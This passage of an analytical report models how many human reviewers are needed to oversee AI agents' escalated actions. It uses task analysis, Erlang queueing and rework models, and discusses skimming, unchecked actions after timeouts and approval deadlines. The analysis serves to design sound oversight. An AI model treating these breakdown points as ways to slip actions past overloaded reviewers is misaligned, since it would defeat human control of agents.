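| Read the request | Always | 20 s | 10 s |
| Open two files | Always | 8 s | 2 s |
| Compare | Always | 40 s | 20 s |
| Decide, clear case | 80% | 10 s | 5 s |
| Decide, unclear case | 20% | 150 s | 100 s |
| Record the decision | Always | 14 s | 4 s |

The averages for opening files and recording decisions come from the keystroke-level model. To open a file, the reviewer finds the link (1.2 seconds), points to it (1.1), clicks (0.2) and waits for the file (an assumed 1.5), for a total of 4 seconds. To record the decision, the reviewer finds the note field, points to it and clicks (2.5), moves a hand to the keyboard (0.4), types 30 characters (8.4), moves the hand back (0.4), checks the entry (1.2), then points to the button and clicks (1.3), for a total of 14.2 seconds. The times for reading, comparing and deciding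 are assumptions, and a real team would have to measure them.

The average time for the decision is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 38 seconds, so the average review takes

20 + 8 + 40 + 38 + 14 = 120 seconds

The spread requires the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the steps vary independently, their variances add up. The variance of the decision has one part from the variation within each kind of case and another from the gap between them:

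0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 100² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (150 − 10)² = 5,156

The other four steps contribute 10² + 2² + 20² + 4² = 520. The total variance is 5,676, so the standard deviation is about 75 seconds, or 63% of the average. The decision accounts for less than a third of the average time but about 91% of the variance. Staffing depends on this spread as well as on the average, because uneven review times lengthen queues.

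Few reviews take close to the average of 120 seconds. Clear cases average 92 seconds and unclear ones 232, so a team that tested its procedure only on clear cases would underestimate the overall average by 23%. If all the keystroke-level times were wrong by 20%, the average would change by only about 4 seconds. But if an unclear decision took five minutes instead of two and a half, the average would rise to 150 seconds, and the team could not have predicted that increase from a table of standard times.

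A simulation is worthwhile when the steps depend on each other. Requests that are hard to decide probably take longer to read and compare, which would widen the spread of review times. A reviewer may also open a third file, go back to the request and open a fourth. Such loops are hard to calculate by hand but easy to add to a network.

### How reviewing differs from handling calls

Gray and colleagues had good reasons to expect accurate predictions. The operators were experts who performed a routine skill and made few errors, and the company knew from its records how common each type of call was. Reviewing AI output meets some of these conditions much better than others.

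An operator handling a call had to determine who would pay, which rate applied and when the connection was complete. Operators were trained in a method for each, so they recognised the situation and carried out a practised sequence. Someone reviewing a long pull request has no such sequence. The reviewer has to work out what the code should do and where it might fail, and two competent people may do this quite differently. John and Kieras restrict GOMS to routine skills, and a standard mental act of 1.2 seconds cannot represent ten minutes of thought.

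Expertise is also harder to maintain when the material changes. The telephone operators already knew their job, but their first month on new equipment was so atypical that Gray and colleagues discarded the data. Similarly, a new version of an AI model can change the length of its outputs and the kinds of mistakes it makes, so even reviewers who know their subject well may need time to adjust. Review times measured before the change may no longer apply.

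A task analysis predicts how long the prescribed procedure takes, but reviewers may not follow it. The telephone workstation would not release a call until the operator had entered all the necessary information, so an operator could not save time by leaving out the billing. Review software usually accepts an approval whether or not the reviewer has read anything. Even when reviewers follow the procedure, a task analysis does not predict how many faults they will catch, so the detection rate must be measured separately, for example with seeded errors.

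The analysis can still help expose skimming. Even a fast typist who never paused to think would need about 11 seconds to open both files in the refund example and type the note. If the log contains many 10-second approvals, reviewers must be skipping steps. A long review is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have stepped away.

The known mix of calls mattered because it let large errors for single call types cancel out, which happens only if some estimates are too high and others too low. An analyst who picks tidy examples as benchmarks will probably underestimate every type of review, and averaging will not correct that. The mix may also change. If unclear cases rise from 20% to 30% of refund requests, the average review takes 134 seconds instead of 120, even though no step has become slower. A new customer group or a new version of the agent could easily cause such a shift.

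One reasonable reply to these doubts is that most tasks include some routine skill even when the main work is creative, as John and Kieras point out. Some escalations are almost entirely routine. Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund if the order number matches, the customer returned the item within 30 days and the amount does not exceed the price paid. An experienced reviewer finds these facts at fixed places on the screen and applies the same rules each time. This is close to the telephone operators' work, so a keystroke-level estimate should be useful. It would be less useful for a coding agent's request to run a script, because the reviewer may also have to read the script.

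Task analysis can also compare two designs for a review screen when the time for judgement is hard to predict. If the shop showed both files next to the request, it would save the 8 seconds that reviewers spend opening them, about 7% of the average review. The time for judgement is the same in both designs, so it cancels out of the comparison, as the conversations did in Project Ernestine. This assumes the new layout does not change how carefully people read, which the shop would have to test.

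The escalations that are easiest to model are also the easiest to automate. Software can check an order number, a date and an amount, and a company with many such requests has good reason to let it. Suppose an automatic check handles half of the clear refund requests. Of every 100 requests, 60 still reach a person, and the unclear share of these rises from a fifth to a third. The average review time rises from 120 seconds to 139. A manager who still used the old average would plan for 120 minutes of work on those 60 requests, when they would take about 139. Some routine reviews will stay with people because a law or a contract requires it. Otherwise, as the filter improves, reviewers get a larger share of unclear cases, whose duration task analysis predicts least well.

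## Queueing models: from arrivals to delays

An organisation that knows its average review time can calculate how much work arrives each hour, but not how long items wait for a reviewer. Call centres have the same problem, and most solve it with Erlang C, a queueing model named after A. K. Erlang, who studied telephone traffic in the early twentieth century. The model's three inputs are the arrival rate, the average service time (here, the review time) and the number of people working. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes how managers apply Erlang C to each half-hour of the day to decide how many staff they need.

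### Random arrivals and random review times

Erlang C assumes that items arrive as a Poisson process, meaning that the average rate is steady and one arrival makes another neither more nor less likely. Telephone calls behave like this because many people might call, each is unlikely to do so in any given minute, and they decide independently. The number of arrivals still varies from hour to hour. If the average is 50 an hour, about 9% of hours have 60 or more.

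*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) tested whether calls arrive in a Poisson pattern, using a year of records from an Israeli bank where about 450,000 callers asked to speak to a person. Within short blocks of time, it found no departure from that pattern large enough to matter in practice. *Call center data analysis and model validation* (Koole, Li and Ding, 2024) found the same for 15-minute intervals in a day of calls to a centre in Rotterdam. Requests from AI agents may well be less regular, since one agent can send many in a row.

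The model also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, so a review is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. If reviews averaged 6 minutes, 19% would take longer than 10. Real service times rarely fit this pattern, and both call-centre studies found that a lognormal distribution fitted better. Analysts keep the exponential because it simplifies the mathematics, but the spread of review times affects the wait, as the next section explains.

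### Little's law and the stability condition

Little's law, which applies to almost any queue, is

L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ the arrival rate and W the average time an item spends there. (This L counts items, whereas Naito's L was reviewer time.) The law holds whatever the pattern of arrivals and whatever order people take the items in, as long as the averages settle down over time.

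If 50 items arrive each hour and each takes a reviewer 6 minutes (0.1 hours), then on average 50 × 0.1 = 5 items are under review at any moment, so five reviewers are busy. Queueing theorists call this number the offered load, R. It equals λ/μ, where λ is the number of items that arrive per hour (here 50) and μ is the number one reviewer can finish in an hour of uninterrupted work (here 10).

The law also applies to the waiting items alone. Many logs, like Manji's, do not separate waiting from active review, but a team with such a log could count the waiting items at random times of day and divide the average count by the arrival rate to get the average wait. If three items are waiting on average and 50 arrive an hour, the average wait is 3.6 minutes.

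With N reviewers, utilisation is ρ = R/N. The queue is stable only if ρ is below 1, so N must exceed R. Otherwise, Erlang C does not apply.

### The Erlang C formula

The formula follows from counting how often the number of items in the system goes up and down. New items arrive at rate λ however many are already there. While n items are present and n is no more than N, each has a reviewer, so the team finishes them at a rate of nμ. With more than N items present, every reviewer is busy and the rate stays at Nμ. Over a long period the system must go from n − 1 items to n as often as it goes back. If p(n) is the share of time with n items present, then

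λ × p(n − 1) = nμ × p(n), for n up to N

λ × p(n − 1) = Nμ × p(n), for n above N

Each share is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before. If the share of time with no items counts as 1, the share with n items is Rⁿ/n! for n up to N, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Beyond N, each further item multiplies the share by ρ. Adding up the cases in which some reviewer is free (F) and those in which all are busy (B) gives

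F = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + R^(N−1)/(N−1)!

B = (R^N/N!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

chance of waiting = B/(F + B)

The last line is the Erlang C formula. Strictly, it gives the share of time that all reviewers are busy, but when items arrive at random moments, the same share of them arrive while all reviewers are busy.

The difference Nμ − λ is the team's spare capacity, the number of items an hour it could finish beyond those that arrive. Items that have to wait do so for 1/(Nμ − λ) hours on average. Since the other items do not wait at all,

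average wait = chance of waiting ÷ (Nμ − λ)

With six reviewers, 50 items arriving an hour and 6 minutes per review, F is 91.4 and B is 130.2, so the chance that an item has to wait is 130.2/221.6, or 59%. Spare capacity is 60 − 50 = 10 items an hour, so the average wait is 6 minutes for items that have to wait. The average wait across all items is 0.59 × 6, or about 3.5 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, all with 6-minute reviews.

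| Items per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Review starts within 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 83% | 59% | 3.5 min | 89% |
| 50 | 7 | 71% | 32% | 1.0 min | 99% |
| 55 | 6 | 92% | 78% | 9.4 min | 66% |
| 55 | 7 | 79% | 46% | 1.8 min | 96% |
| 60 | 6 | 100% | – | No stable wait | – |
| 60 | 7 | 86% | 61% | 3.7 min | 88% |

With six reviewers, a 10% rise in arrivals, from 50 to 55 items an hour, makes the average wait more than two and a half times as long, mainly because spare capacity halves from 10 items an hour to 5. At 60 arrivals an hour, there is no spare capacity left. Adding a seventh reviewer increases the staff by one-sixth and cuts the average wait at 50 items an hour by almost three-quarters.

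Large teams can safely run at higher utilisation than small ones. Gans and colleagues describe a rule of thumb in which the number of staff needed beyond the offered load grows with the square root of that load. In one of their examples, a call centre with an offered load of 400 needs about 34 extra people and runs at 92% utilisation, even though delay costs it ten times as much per hour as staff do. With six reviewers at 92% utilisation, the average wait is 9.4 minutes, so a small review team should not adopt a large call centre's utilisation target.

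### Deadlines and the SARC rule

An average wait of 3.5 minutes sounds safe if an action can be undone for ten, but some items wait much longer than the average. Under the same assumptions, the chance that an item waits longer than a time T is

chance of waiting × e^(−(Nμ − λ)T)

where e is about 2.718 and T is in hours. For the team of six, 11% of items wait more than ten minutes, which is between five and six an hour. When arrivals rise from 50 to 55, the number of late items rises to nearly 19 an hour. Five more arrivals an hour thus make about 13 more items late.

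Besanson builds a deadline into SARC. An organisation would use Erlang C to calculate the expected wait for an operator and compare it with the reversibility window, the time left to undo the action. If the wait is longer, escalation is too slow to count as oversight. The organisation can then add operators or block that kind of action outright. Whatever the expected wait, the system denies any action that no operator can handle within the window.

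He also suggests giving the agent a summary of the rules, so that it proposes fewer actions that need approval. When the queue is close to full capacity, he expects that halving requests this way would help more than hiring. This holds in the example, where halving arrivals to 25 an hour cuts the average wait to about 5 seconds, while adding a seventh reviewer cuts it to roughly a minute.

But comparing the window with the expected wait is too lenient. In Besanson's example of a large purchase order, the window is 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The six reviewers would pass his test even at 55 items an hour, when the average wait would be 9.4 minutes and a third of the reviews would start too late. The expected wait also leaves out the time spent on the review itself, though the operator has to decide before the window closes. At 50 items an hour, if late items stayed in the queue, 37% of decisions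 would come more than ten minutes after the request. Hiring more reviewers could not reduce this below 19%, because that share of reviews take more than ten minutes even without a wait. The 19% depends on the assumption that review times are exponential, so a team should use its own measured times instead. A better test would be the share of decisions made before the window closes.

Two details of the proposal could mislead someone who applies it. Besanson defines the arrival rate per agent, but the formula needs the total from all agents that share operators. If 25 agents each send two requests an hour, λ is 50 per hour. He also lists a tighter escalation rule as a remedy for long waits, though he notes elsewhere that this sends operators more items and lengthens the wait. A tighter rule could help only if operators received each request early enough to make up for the longer queue.

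Denial by default is the stronger part of the proposal because it does not depend on an accurate estimate of the wait. If the organisation underestimates the wait, the system refuses orders instead of letting them through unchecked, and people will probably complain about the refusals. Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task and did not intend the results as an estimate of its performance in real use.

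### Erlang A and items that leave the queue

A system that denies late requests removes items from the queue, which Erlang C does not allow for. Erlang A does (the A stands for abandonment). It gives each item a random patience, the longest it will wait for a review to start, and an item whose patience runs out leaves. The model has an answer even when utilisation would be above 1, because a longer queue makes more items leave. It also has a simple consequence:

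share of items that leave = average wait ÷ average patience

Here the average wait includes the time that items spend in the queue before leaving. With six reviewers, 6-minute reviews and an average patience of ten minutes, the model gives these results:

| Items per hour | Average wait | Share that leave | Leave per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8 min | 8% | 4 |
| 60 | 1.4 min | 14% | 8 |
| 100 | 4.0 min | 40% | 40 |

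At 100 items an hour, the team receives two-thirds more work than it can do, and 40 items an hour leave without a review. Yet the average wait is only half a minute longer than the wait Erlang C predicts at 50 items an hour.

A queueing model can greatly overestimate waits at a call centre if it ignores even the few callers who hang up. Gans and colleagues examined half an hour at a centre with 223 agents on duty. Under the Erlang C model, which assumes that no one hangs up, the agents would have had more work than they could ever finish. Even with two more agents, the model predicted a wait of almost seven minutes, roughly ten times too long.

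Brown and colleagues compared Erlang A with three hours at the bank. In the busiest hour, callers waited 119 seconds on average and 23.4% hung up, while the model gave 113 seconds and 20.9%. They chose the model's average patience to fit the data, so this is evidence that the model can describe a real queue, but not that it would have predicted this one.

A software timeout is usually fixed, while callers' patience varies. A fixed ten-minute limit removes fewer items than a limit that varies but averages ten minutes. At 50 items an hour, the fixed limit removes about 2% of items before their review starts, compared with 8% for the varying limit. If no items left the queue, 11% would wait more than ten minutes. The fixed limit removes far fewer than that because each item that leaves shortens the queue for those behind it.

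Callers decide for themselves when to hang up, but someone has to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers an AI agent's request. The agent can wait, as it does in four of the five harnesses mentioned earlier. If its request stays in the queue without limit, Erlang C is the right model, and Little's law gives the average number of idle agents. With six reviewers and 50 requests an hour, a request takes 9.5 minutes on average including the review, so about eight agents are idle at any moment. To reduce this idle time, *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes that the system save the details of the suspended action and tell the agent how long approval is likely to take, so that the agent can carry on with other tasks. The reviewers still have just as much to do, or more if those tasks produce further requests.

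Alternatively, the system can refuse the request, as in SARC. If the agent then retries with a slightly different action, the new request joins the queue, so requests arrive more often than separate tasks do. The third option is to let the action proceed without review, so that the share of items that leave the queue is also the share that nobody checks. At 60 items an hour, the 14% in the table could mean about eight abandoned tasks, refused orders or unchecked orders an hour.

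Some departures from the queue are harmless. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that keeps searching for missing information after asking a person for it, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. A log should therefore record why each item left.

### Assumptions and the direction of their errors

Erlang C assumes independent arrivals. Agents break this assumption in two ways, with opposite effects. A faulty update or a badly worded instruction can make many agents ask for help at once. Such bursts make real waits longer than the model predicts, and they are a particular problem when one person supervises many systems. But an agent that stops until someone answers cannot send another request in the meantime. If a few agents produce all the requests, arrivals slow down as the queue grows, and the model overestimates the wait.

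The model also assumes that reviewers are as fast and accurate with forty items waiting as with none. If reviews took 10% longer under pressure, the average wait for the team of six would rise from 3.5 minutes to 10.3, so an estimate based on quiet periods would be far too low. Brown and colleagues found that the bank's calls were longest at the busiest times of day, but they could not establish why.

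If reviewers skim instead, Erlang C overestimates the wait. Taking 36 seconds off each 6-minute review would cut the average wait to 1.5 minutes, which gives a team under pressure a strong reason to hurry. Skimming would also lower the detection rate, which Erlang C does not include. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of when an AI system should pass work to people, acknowledges the same limitation and suggests that future models let speed or accuracy fall as the backlog grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from modelling rather than a study of reviewers, that a safety filter that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can produce worse results than one that sends five, because routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one.

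A third assumption is that the averages are stable. Suppose arrivals alternate between long spells at 45 an hour and equally long spells at 55. The average is still 50, but items wait 5.9 minutes on average instead of 3.5, because the busy spells add more delay than the quiet ones save. A model that assumes a constant rate therefore predicts too short a wait when the rate varies. The rate is also hard to forecast. On eight Sundays in late 1999, the bank received an average of 163 calls about stock trading, with a variance of 475. If the rate had been the same every Sunday, the variance would have been close to 163. Because the wait is so sensitive to the arrival rate, any estimate needs a check of how much errors in the inputs would change it.

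The formula also leaves out any backlog from earlier hours. If agents work overnight and 40 items are waiting when six reviewers start in the morning, the team needs about four hours to catch up, because it can review only 10 more items an hour than arrive. The first new item that morning waits about 40 minutes if the reviewers take items in order of arrival.

Finally, Erlang C assumes that any free reviewer can take the next item, so it predicts waits that are too short when this isn't true. Many teams assign each pull request to a named person. If six reviewers have separate queues and each receives a random sixth of the 50 items an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes instead of 3.5, because items wait for one person while others are idle. Specialisation has a similar effect. Twelve reviewers who share 100 items an hour have an average wait of 1.3 minutes, but if six can review only security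 questions and the other six only payments, with half the items each, the average wait is 3.5 minutes.

Reviewers also take breaks. At the Rotterdam centre, breaks took up 6.7% of the time agents spent on calls, waiting for calls or on break. If breaks reduced the six reviewers' capacity by the same share, the average wait would roughly double to 7 minutes. When Koole and colleagues compared simulations with the centre's actual performance, leaving out breaks, or differences in speed between agents, made the predictions highly inaccurate.

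Robbins's *Evaluating the Performance of the Erlang Models for Call Centers* relaxed several of these assumptions together in simulations and found that Erlang C tends to predict worse service than callers receive. Erlang A was more accurate overall but often too optimistic, so planners who rely on it may hire too few people. Erlang C's predictions are too pessimistic probably mainly because real callers hang up. AI agents that wait without limit never abandon the queue, so an organisation using Erlang C for their requests cannot count on the same margin of safety.

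When several assumptions fail at once, an analyst can instead simulate the queue with measured review times, separate specialisms and realistic bursts. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) does something similar for software teams in which developers supervise agents and deal with problems the agents cannot solve. It searches for the cheapest team that can keep up with the work, ruling out teams whose developers lack the hours to supervise their agents. If a simulation gives every reviewer the same speed and accuracy at all times, it misses the effects of variation in either, as the formula does.

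## How rework and uneven review times lengthen queues

Erlang C assumes exponential review times, which have a standard deviation equal to their average. The refund reviews in the earlier example vary less, with a standard deviation of 63% of their average. Review times for AI output can also vary much more than Erlang C assumes, particularly when errors that pass review come back to the same people for correction. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo analyze how this rework affects a queue and conclude that an AI tool can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer.

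### The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

Their main tool is a formula that Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin developed in the early 1930s. It covers a single reviewer who takes one task at a time, with Poisson arrivals but any distribution of review times:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The first factor reflects load, and is 1 at 50% utilisation and 9 at 90%. The second reflects variability. It is 0.5 if every review takes the same time and 1 if the times are exponential. For the refund reviews it is 0.70, so with one reviewer they would wait 30% less than an exponential model predicts. The last factor sets the scale, since reviews that take twice as long at the same utilisation produce waits that are twice as long.

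The formula follows from Little's law. Let W be the average wait and S the average review time. A new task finds λW others waiting on average, and these take λW × S = ρW to review. The reviewer is also busy with a task for a share ρ of the time, and that task has (1 + c²)/2 × S left to run on average. So

W = ρW + ρ × (1 + c²)/2 × S

and solving for W gives the formula. If every review takes exactly an hour, a new task finds half an hour left on the current one, on average. If review times vary, it finds more, because long reviews fill more of the day and a new task is more likely to arrive during one of them.

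### Shorter tasks and longer waits

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the human time for an AI-assisted task is the review time, plus rework if an error escapes:

average human time = review time + chance of an escaped error × average rework time

In Naito's accounting, the chance of an escaped error is p × (1 − d). In their example, a task takes a person 1 hour on average without AI, with a standard deviation of 19 minutes (c² = 0.10). With AI, each task needs half an hour of review and has a 15% chance of rework. The average is 51 minutes per task, so rework must average 2 hours 20 minutes when it happens. The standard deviation is 57 minutes (c² = 1.25), which is three times the standard deviation without AI.

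Tasks with rework are 15% of the total but take up half of the reviewer's working time. A task that arrives while the reviewer is busy waits an average of 57 minutes just for the current task to finish, which is longer than the 51 minutes an average task takes. With manual work, that wait averages 33 minutes.

| Tasks per hour | Utilisation, manual | Utilisation, with AI | Average wait, manual | Average wait, with AI |
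|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 21% | 0.18 h | 0.26 h |
| 0.5 | 50% | 43% | 0.55 h | 0.71 h |
| 0.76 | 76% | 65% | 1.74 h | 1.75 h |
| 0.9 | 90% | 77% | 4.95 h | 3.11 h |
| 1.0 | 100% | 85% | No stable wait | 5.42 h |

At 0.5 tasks an hour, AI reduces the load factor only from 1 to 0.74 while the variability factor doubles from 0.55 to 1.125, so the wait rises. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the load factor falls from 9 to 3.3, which matters more than the added variability. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Below that rate, AI saves human time and lengthens the queue, a combination that Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance wedge. In general, AI shortens the wait if

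S²(1 + c²)/(1 − ρ)

is smaller with AI than without it. At 0.5 tasks an hour, c² would have to be below 0.75 for this to hold, but at 0.9 it could be as high as 2.58.

In the model, a mixture of AI and manual work is never best. If sending one more task through AI shortens the wait, sending all of them shortens it the most. This result assumes that all tasks are alike. A team that could tell in advance which tasks AI handles badly would do better to keep those manual.

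The example overstates the problem for most users because it includes only the wait before work starts. At 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait and the work together take 1.55 hours without AI and 1.56 hours with it. The AI route is faster in total at most arrival rates, and at the rest it takes no more than about a minute longer.

The result also depends on the assumed 15% chance of rework. With everything else in the example unchanged, a chance below 12% would mean that AI shortens the wait even at 0.5 tasks an hour. Above 21%, AI would no longer save any human time. The variance wedge at that arrival rate therefore occurs only if the chance of rework is between 12% and 21%.

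Rework can also outweigh the time a team saves by hurrying its reviews. Suppose the reviewer cuts each review by 6 minutes and the chance of an escaped error rises from 15% to 20%. The 5 extra errors in every 100 tasks add 700 minutes of rework, while the shorter reviews save 600. With 0.5 tasks arriving per hour, the average wait rises from 42 minutes to 50. Skimming shortens a queue permanently only if someone else corrects the errors or nobody does.

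### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

When manual work takes more time than the team has, AI may be able to stop the backlog from growing. Let x be the share of tasks that go through AI. The average human time per task is

(1 − x) × manual time + x × AI-assisted time

and the queue is stable if this average, multiplied by the arrival rate, is less than the human time available. AI can therefore help only if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task manually. How quickly the AI produces a draft doesn't enter the condition. Solving for x gives the minimum share:

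x > (work arriving if all tasks were manual − time available) ÷ (arrival rate × time saved per task)

Suppose 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and one person is available. Doing them all manually would take 66 minutes of work per hour, 6 more than the person has. Each task that goes through AI saves 9 minutes, so to keep up, the person must send at least two-thirds of a task per hour through AI, or 61% of arrivals. The minimum is 32% at 1.05 tasks an hour and 87% at 1.15. Above 1.18, the person could not keep up even if every task went through AI.

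A stable queue can still be very slow. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the average wait is almost 14 hours even if all tasks go through AI, and longer if fewer do. If a team used AI for just over 61% of its tasks, its backlog would eventually stop growing, but only after becoming very large.

AI may also prevent overload only briefly. In this example, it raises the largest manageable arrival rate by 18%. Naito shows that if capacity stays fixed while load grows at a steady annual rate g, multiplying capacity by k postpones overload by ln k ÷ ln(1 + g) years. At 30% growth, one of his illustrative rates, an 18% gain postpones overload by about seven months.

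Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the calculation goes wrong if the measured workflow leaves out escaped errors. Suppose the manager in the example counts only the half-hour reviews. Each task then seems to save 30 minutes instead of 9, and sending 18% of tasks through AI seems sufficient. But if the rework returns to the same person, 64 minutes of work still arrive every hour at that share. If the rework goes to customers or another department, the team's queue is stable only because they are doing part of the team's work.

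### Several reviewers and uneven arrivals

The model represents a team as a single server, as if everyone worked on one task together before moving on to the next. A long correction in the model therefore holds up the entire queue, while in a real team it occupies one person and colleagues continue with other tasks.

This difference is large enough to reverse the main result. A common approximation for several reviewers multiplies the Erlang C wait by (1 + c²)/2. For six reviewers and three tasks an hour, the same 50% manual utilisation as before, it gives an average wait of 1.1 minutes for manual work and 0.9 minutes with AI. At 4.5 tasks an hour, the waits are 9.3 and 6.4 minutes. With Bartolucci and Vivo's review and rework times, tasks wait less with AI at every load when six reviewers share a queue. At three tasks an hour, the variance wedge would return only if c² exceeded about 1.9.

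The single-server version still fits reviews assigned to a named person, as many pull requests are, and reviews that only one specialist on a team can do, such as security reviews. *Operating Imperfect AI* models experts as separate people but uses exponentially distributed review times, so it leaves out the mix of many short reviews and occasional long corrections that makes review times more variable and queues longer.

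For arrivals that come in bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation by the mathematician John Kingman. It replaces the 1 in (1 + c²)/2 with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are, which is 1 for Poisson arrivals and higher for bursts. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the variance wedge worse, but the approximation implies that bursts lessen it in their example. At 0.5 tasks an hour and an irregularity of 2, the wait is 1.05 hours for manual work and 1.02 hours with AI. Bursts lengthen both waits, but they add the same amount to both variability factors, so the difference in review times matters relatively less. Kingman's approximation is most accurate near full utilisation and only rough at 50%, so the example doesn't prove that bursts are harmless, but it is a reason to measure the arrivals.

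### Rework that returns later

Errors are usually found after the reviewer has moved on, but the model treats review and rework as one continuous block. Queueing theorists have studied returning work for decades, for example in *A Single-Server Queue with Feedback* (1963), which grew out of problems in telephone traffic. *Erlang-R* (Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum, 2014) models returning work in hospitals, where an emergency patient sees a doctor, leaves for tests and comes back. If a patient needs another visit with probability q after each one, the average patient makes 1/(1 − q) visits, and the doctors' load is that many times the load from first visits.

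Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum show that when patients arrive at a steady rate, a planner can treat all of a patient's visits as one longer service and still calculate the right number of staff. This supports Bartolucci and Vivo's stability condition, which depends only on total work. Their waiting times are less reliable because they treat a review and its correction as one block of work. If rework came back as a separate job after a long and irregular delay, the average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour would be about 33 minutes, almost exactly the same as for manual work, instead of 42. Tasks with errors would queue twice, but other tasks would no longer wait behind both steps at once.

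When the arrival rate varies, merging the visits can also put work in the wrong week. Suppose one person reviews 60 AI-written reports in the last week of each four-week period and 20 in each of the other weeks, and errors come back two weeks later. With the same times as before, the busy week has 30 hours of review and 7 of rework from an earlier, quiet week. The total of 37 hours fits into a 40-hour week, but the merged model predicts 51. Two weeks later the person has 31 hours of work, 21 of them rework from the busy week, but the merged model predicts 17, as it does for every quiet week. The lower peak agrees with Yom-Tov and Mandelbaum's finding that returns tend to smooth the peaks in staffing needs. If errors took four weeks to come back, the rework would fall in the next busy week and the merged model would be right.

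Zhou, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity*, cite Bartolucci and Vivo and extend the analysis to several experts and repeat visits. In their model, an AI workflow that fails a check can try to repair itself or ask an expert to find the fault, and it is more likely to ask when the experts are less busy. When they simulated the same incoming work with three experts instead of one, the share of workflows that asked for help at the first opportunity rose from 44% to 89%, and expert time per workflow roughly doubled. The load on each expert therefore fell by only 30%, rather than the two-thirds it would have fallen if requests had stayed the same.

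Adding experts can also reduce the demand for their time. In a smaller example that Zhou and colleagues solved exactly, a second expert cut total expert time by a quarter. With only one expert, a workflow requested help immediately because the expert might be busy later, whereas with two it could try a repair first and request help only if that failed. Whether adding experts raises or lowers demand, a manager who projected past requests onto a larger team would get the load wrong.

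### Missing evidence and the logs that could supply it

Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not fit them to any workplace. No published study since then seems to have fitted such numbers to one. Zhou and colleagues come closest to field data. They simulated a repair queue based on 177 real software defects, and access to diagnosis raised the share of repairs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points. However, an AI model that had been given the correct repair wrote the diagnostic reports, so the experiment did not measure any human expert's time.

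Surveys suggest that rework is common, but they don't show how often reviewers miss errors. In a survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026), 6,000 workers said they saved about 11 hours a week with AI and spent more than six checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. They also said that over a third of sessions needed a restart or substantial rework. Users noticed these failures, so in the model they would mostly count as review. Glean, an AI company, sponsors the institute that published the survey.

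Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) describes a Workday study in which rework used up nearly 40% of the time that AI saved. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, reviewing a draft takes 30 minutes less than doing the task manually, but rework uses up an average of 21 of those minutes, or 70%. If rework used up only 40%, and each correction still took as long, about 9% of tasks would need rework and AI would shorten the wait at every arrival rate. The comparison is loose, because Workday's figure includes fact-checking and probably leaves out errors that other people had to correct, but it suggests that the example is somewhat pessimistic.

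*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, 2026) reports that 28.3% of 33,707 pull requests from coding agents merged instantly, while others stalled in repeated revision. This resembles the model's pattern of many quick reviews and a few long ones. However, records of how long tasks stay open cannot settle whether review times follow that pattern, because they include waiting time and an instant merge may involve no review.

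To check the model, an organisation would need to log when each task arrived, whether it went through AI, and when each person started and stopped working on it. It would also need to link every later correction, complaint or audit to the original task and record the time it took, including time spent by other departments. The organisation could use these logs to calculate the average human time, how much it varied, and the utilisation. It could then predict the average wait for a later period and compare this with the waits it recorded.

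The log must cover many tasks because rare cases have so much influence. If 15 of the first 100 tasks need rework, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, that range includes rates at which AI shortens the queue and rates at which it saves no time. Variability is even harder to estimate. If 100 tasks matched the averages in the example, adding one 12-hour task would raise c² from 1.25 to about 2.3. The log must also track each task until most errors have had time to appear, because a log that stops at approval records every task as a half-hour review.

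## How reviewers' speed and accuracy change under load

The queueing models above assume that reviewers' speed and accuracy don't depend on the length of the queue. In practice both change, but how much is hard to establish. Few experiments have varied the load on people reviewing AI output, and one of the largest is a company's test of its own product.

### Busy time and the 70% limit

An often cited rule is that people who supervise machines should be busy no more than about 70% of the time. Papers that use it usually trace it to David Schmidt's 1978 queueing analysis of air traffic controllers' workload and to an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007). Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance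 and were less aware of the situation. They concluded that 70% busy time was a valid threshold for predicting such a decline.

This is weak evidence for a general limit on review. An experiment with three loads cannot show that performance falls at 70% rather than 60% or 80%. Participants with more missiles also had more to keep in mind at once, whereas someone reviewing pull requests can finish one before opening the next. A team might still choose 70% because spare capacity shortens waits, even if busy reviewers make no more mistakes than idle ones.

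Two experiments with AI output varied something close to utilisation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. In about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgement for the system's wrong one, and time pressure did not change how often this happened. Time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger, but this finding rests only on descriptive statistics.

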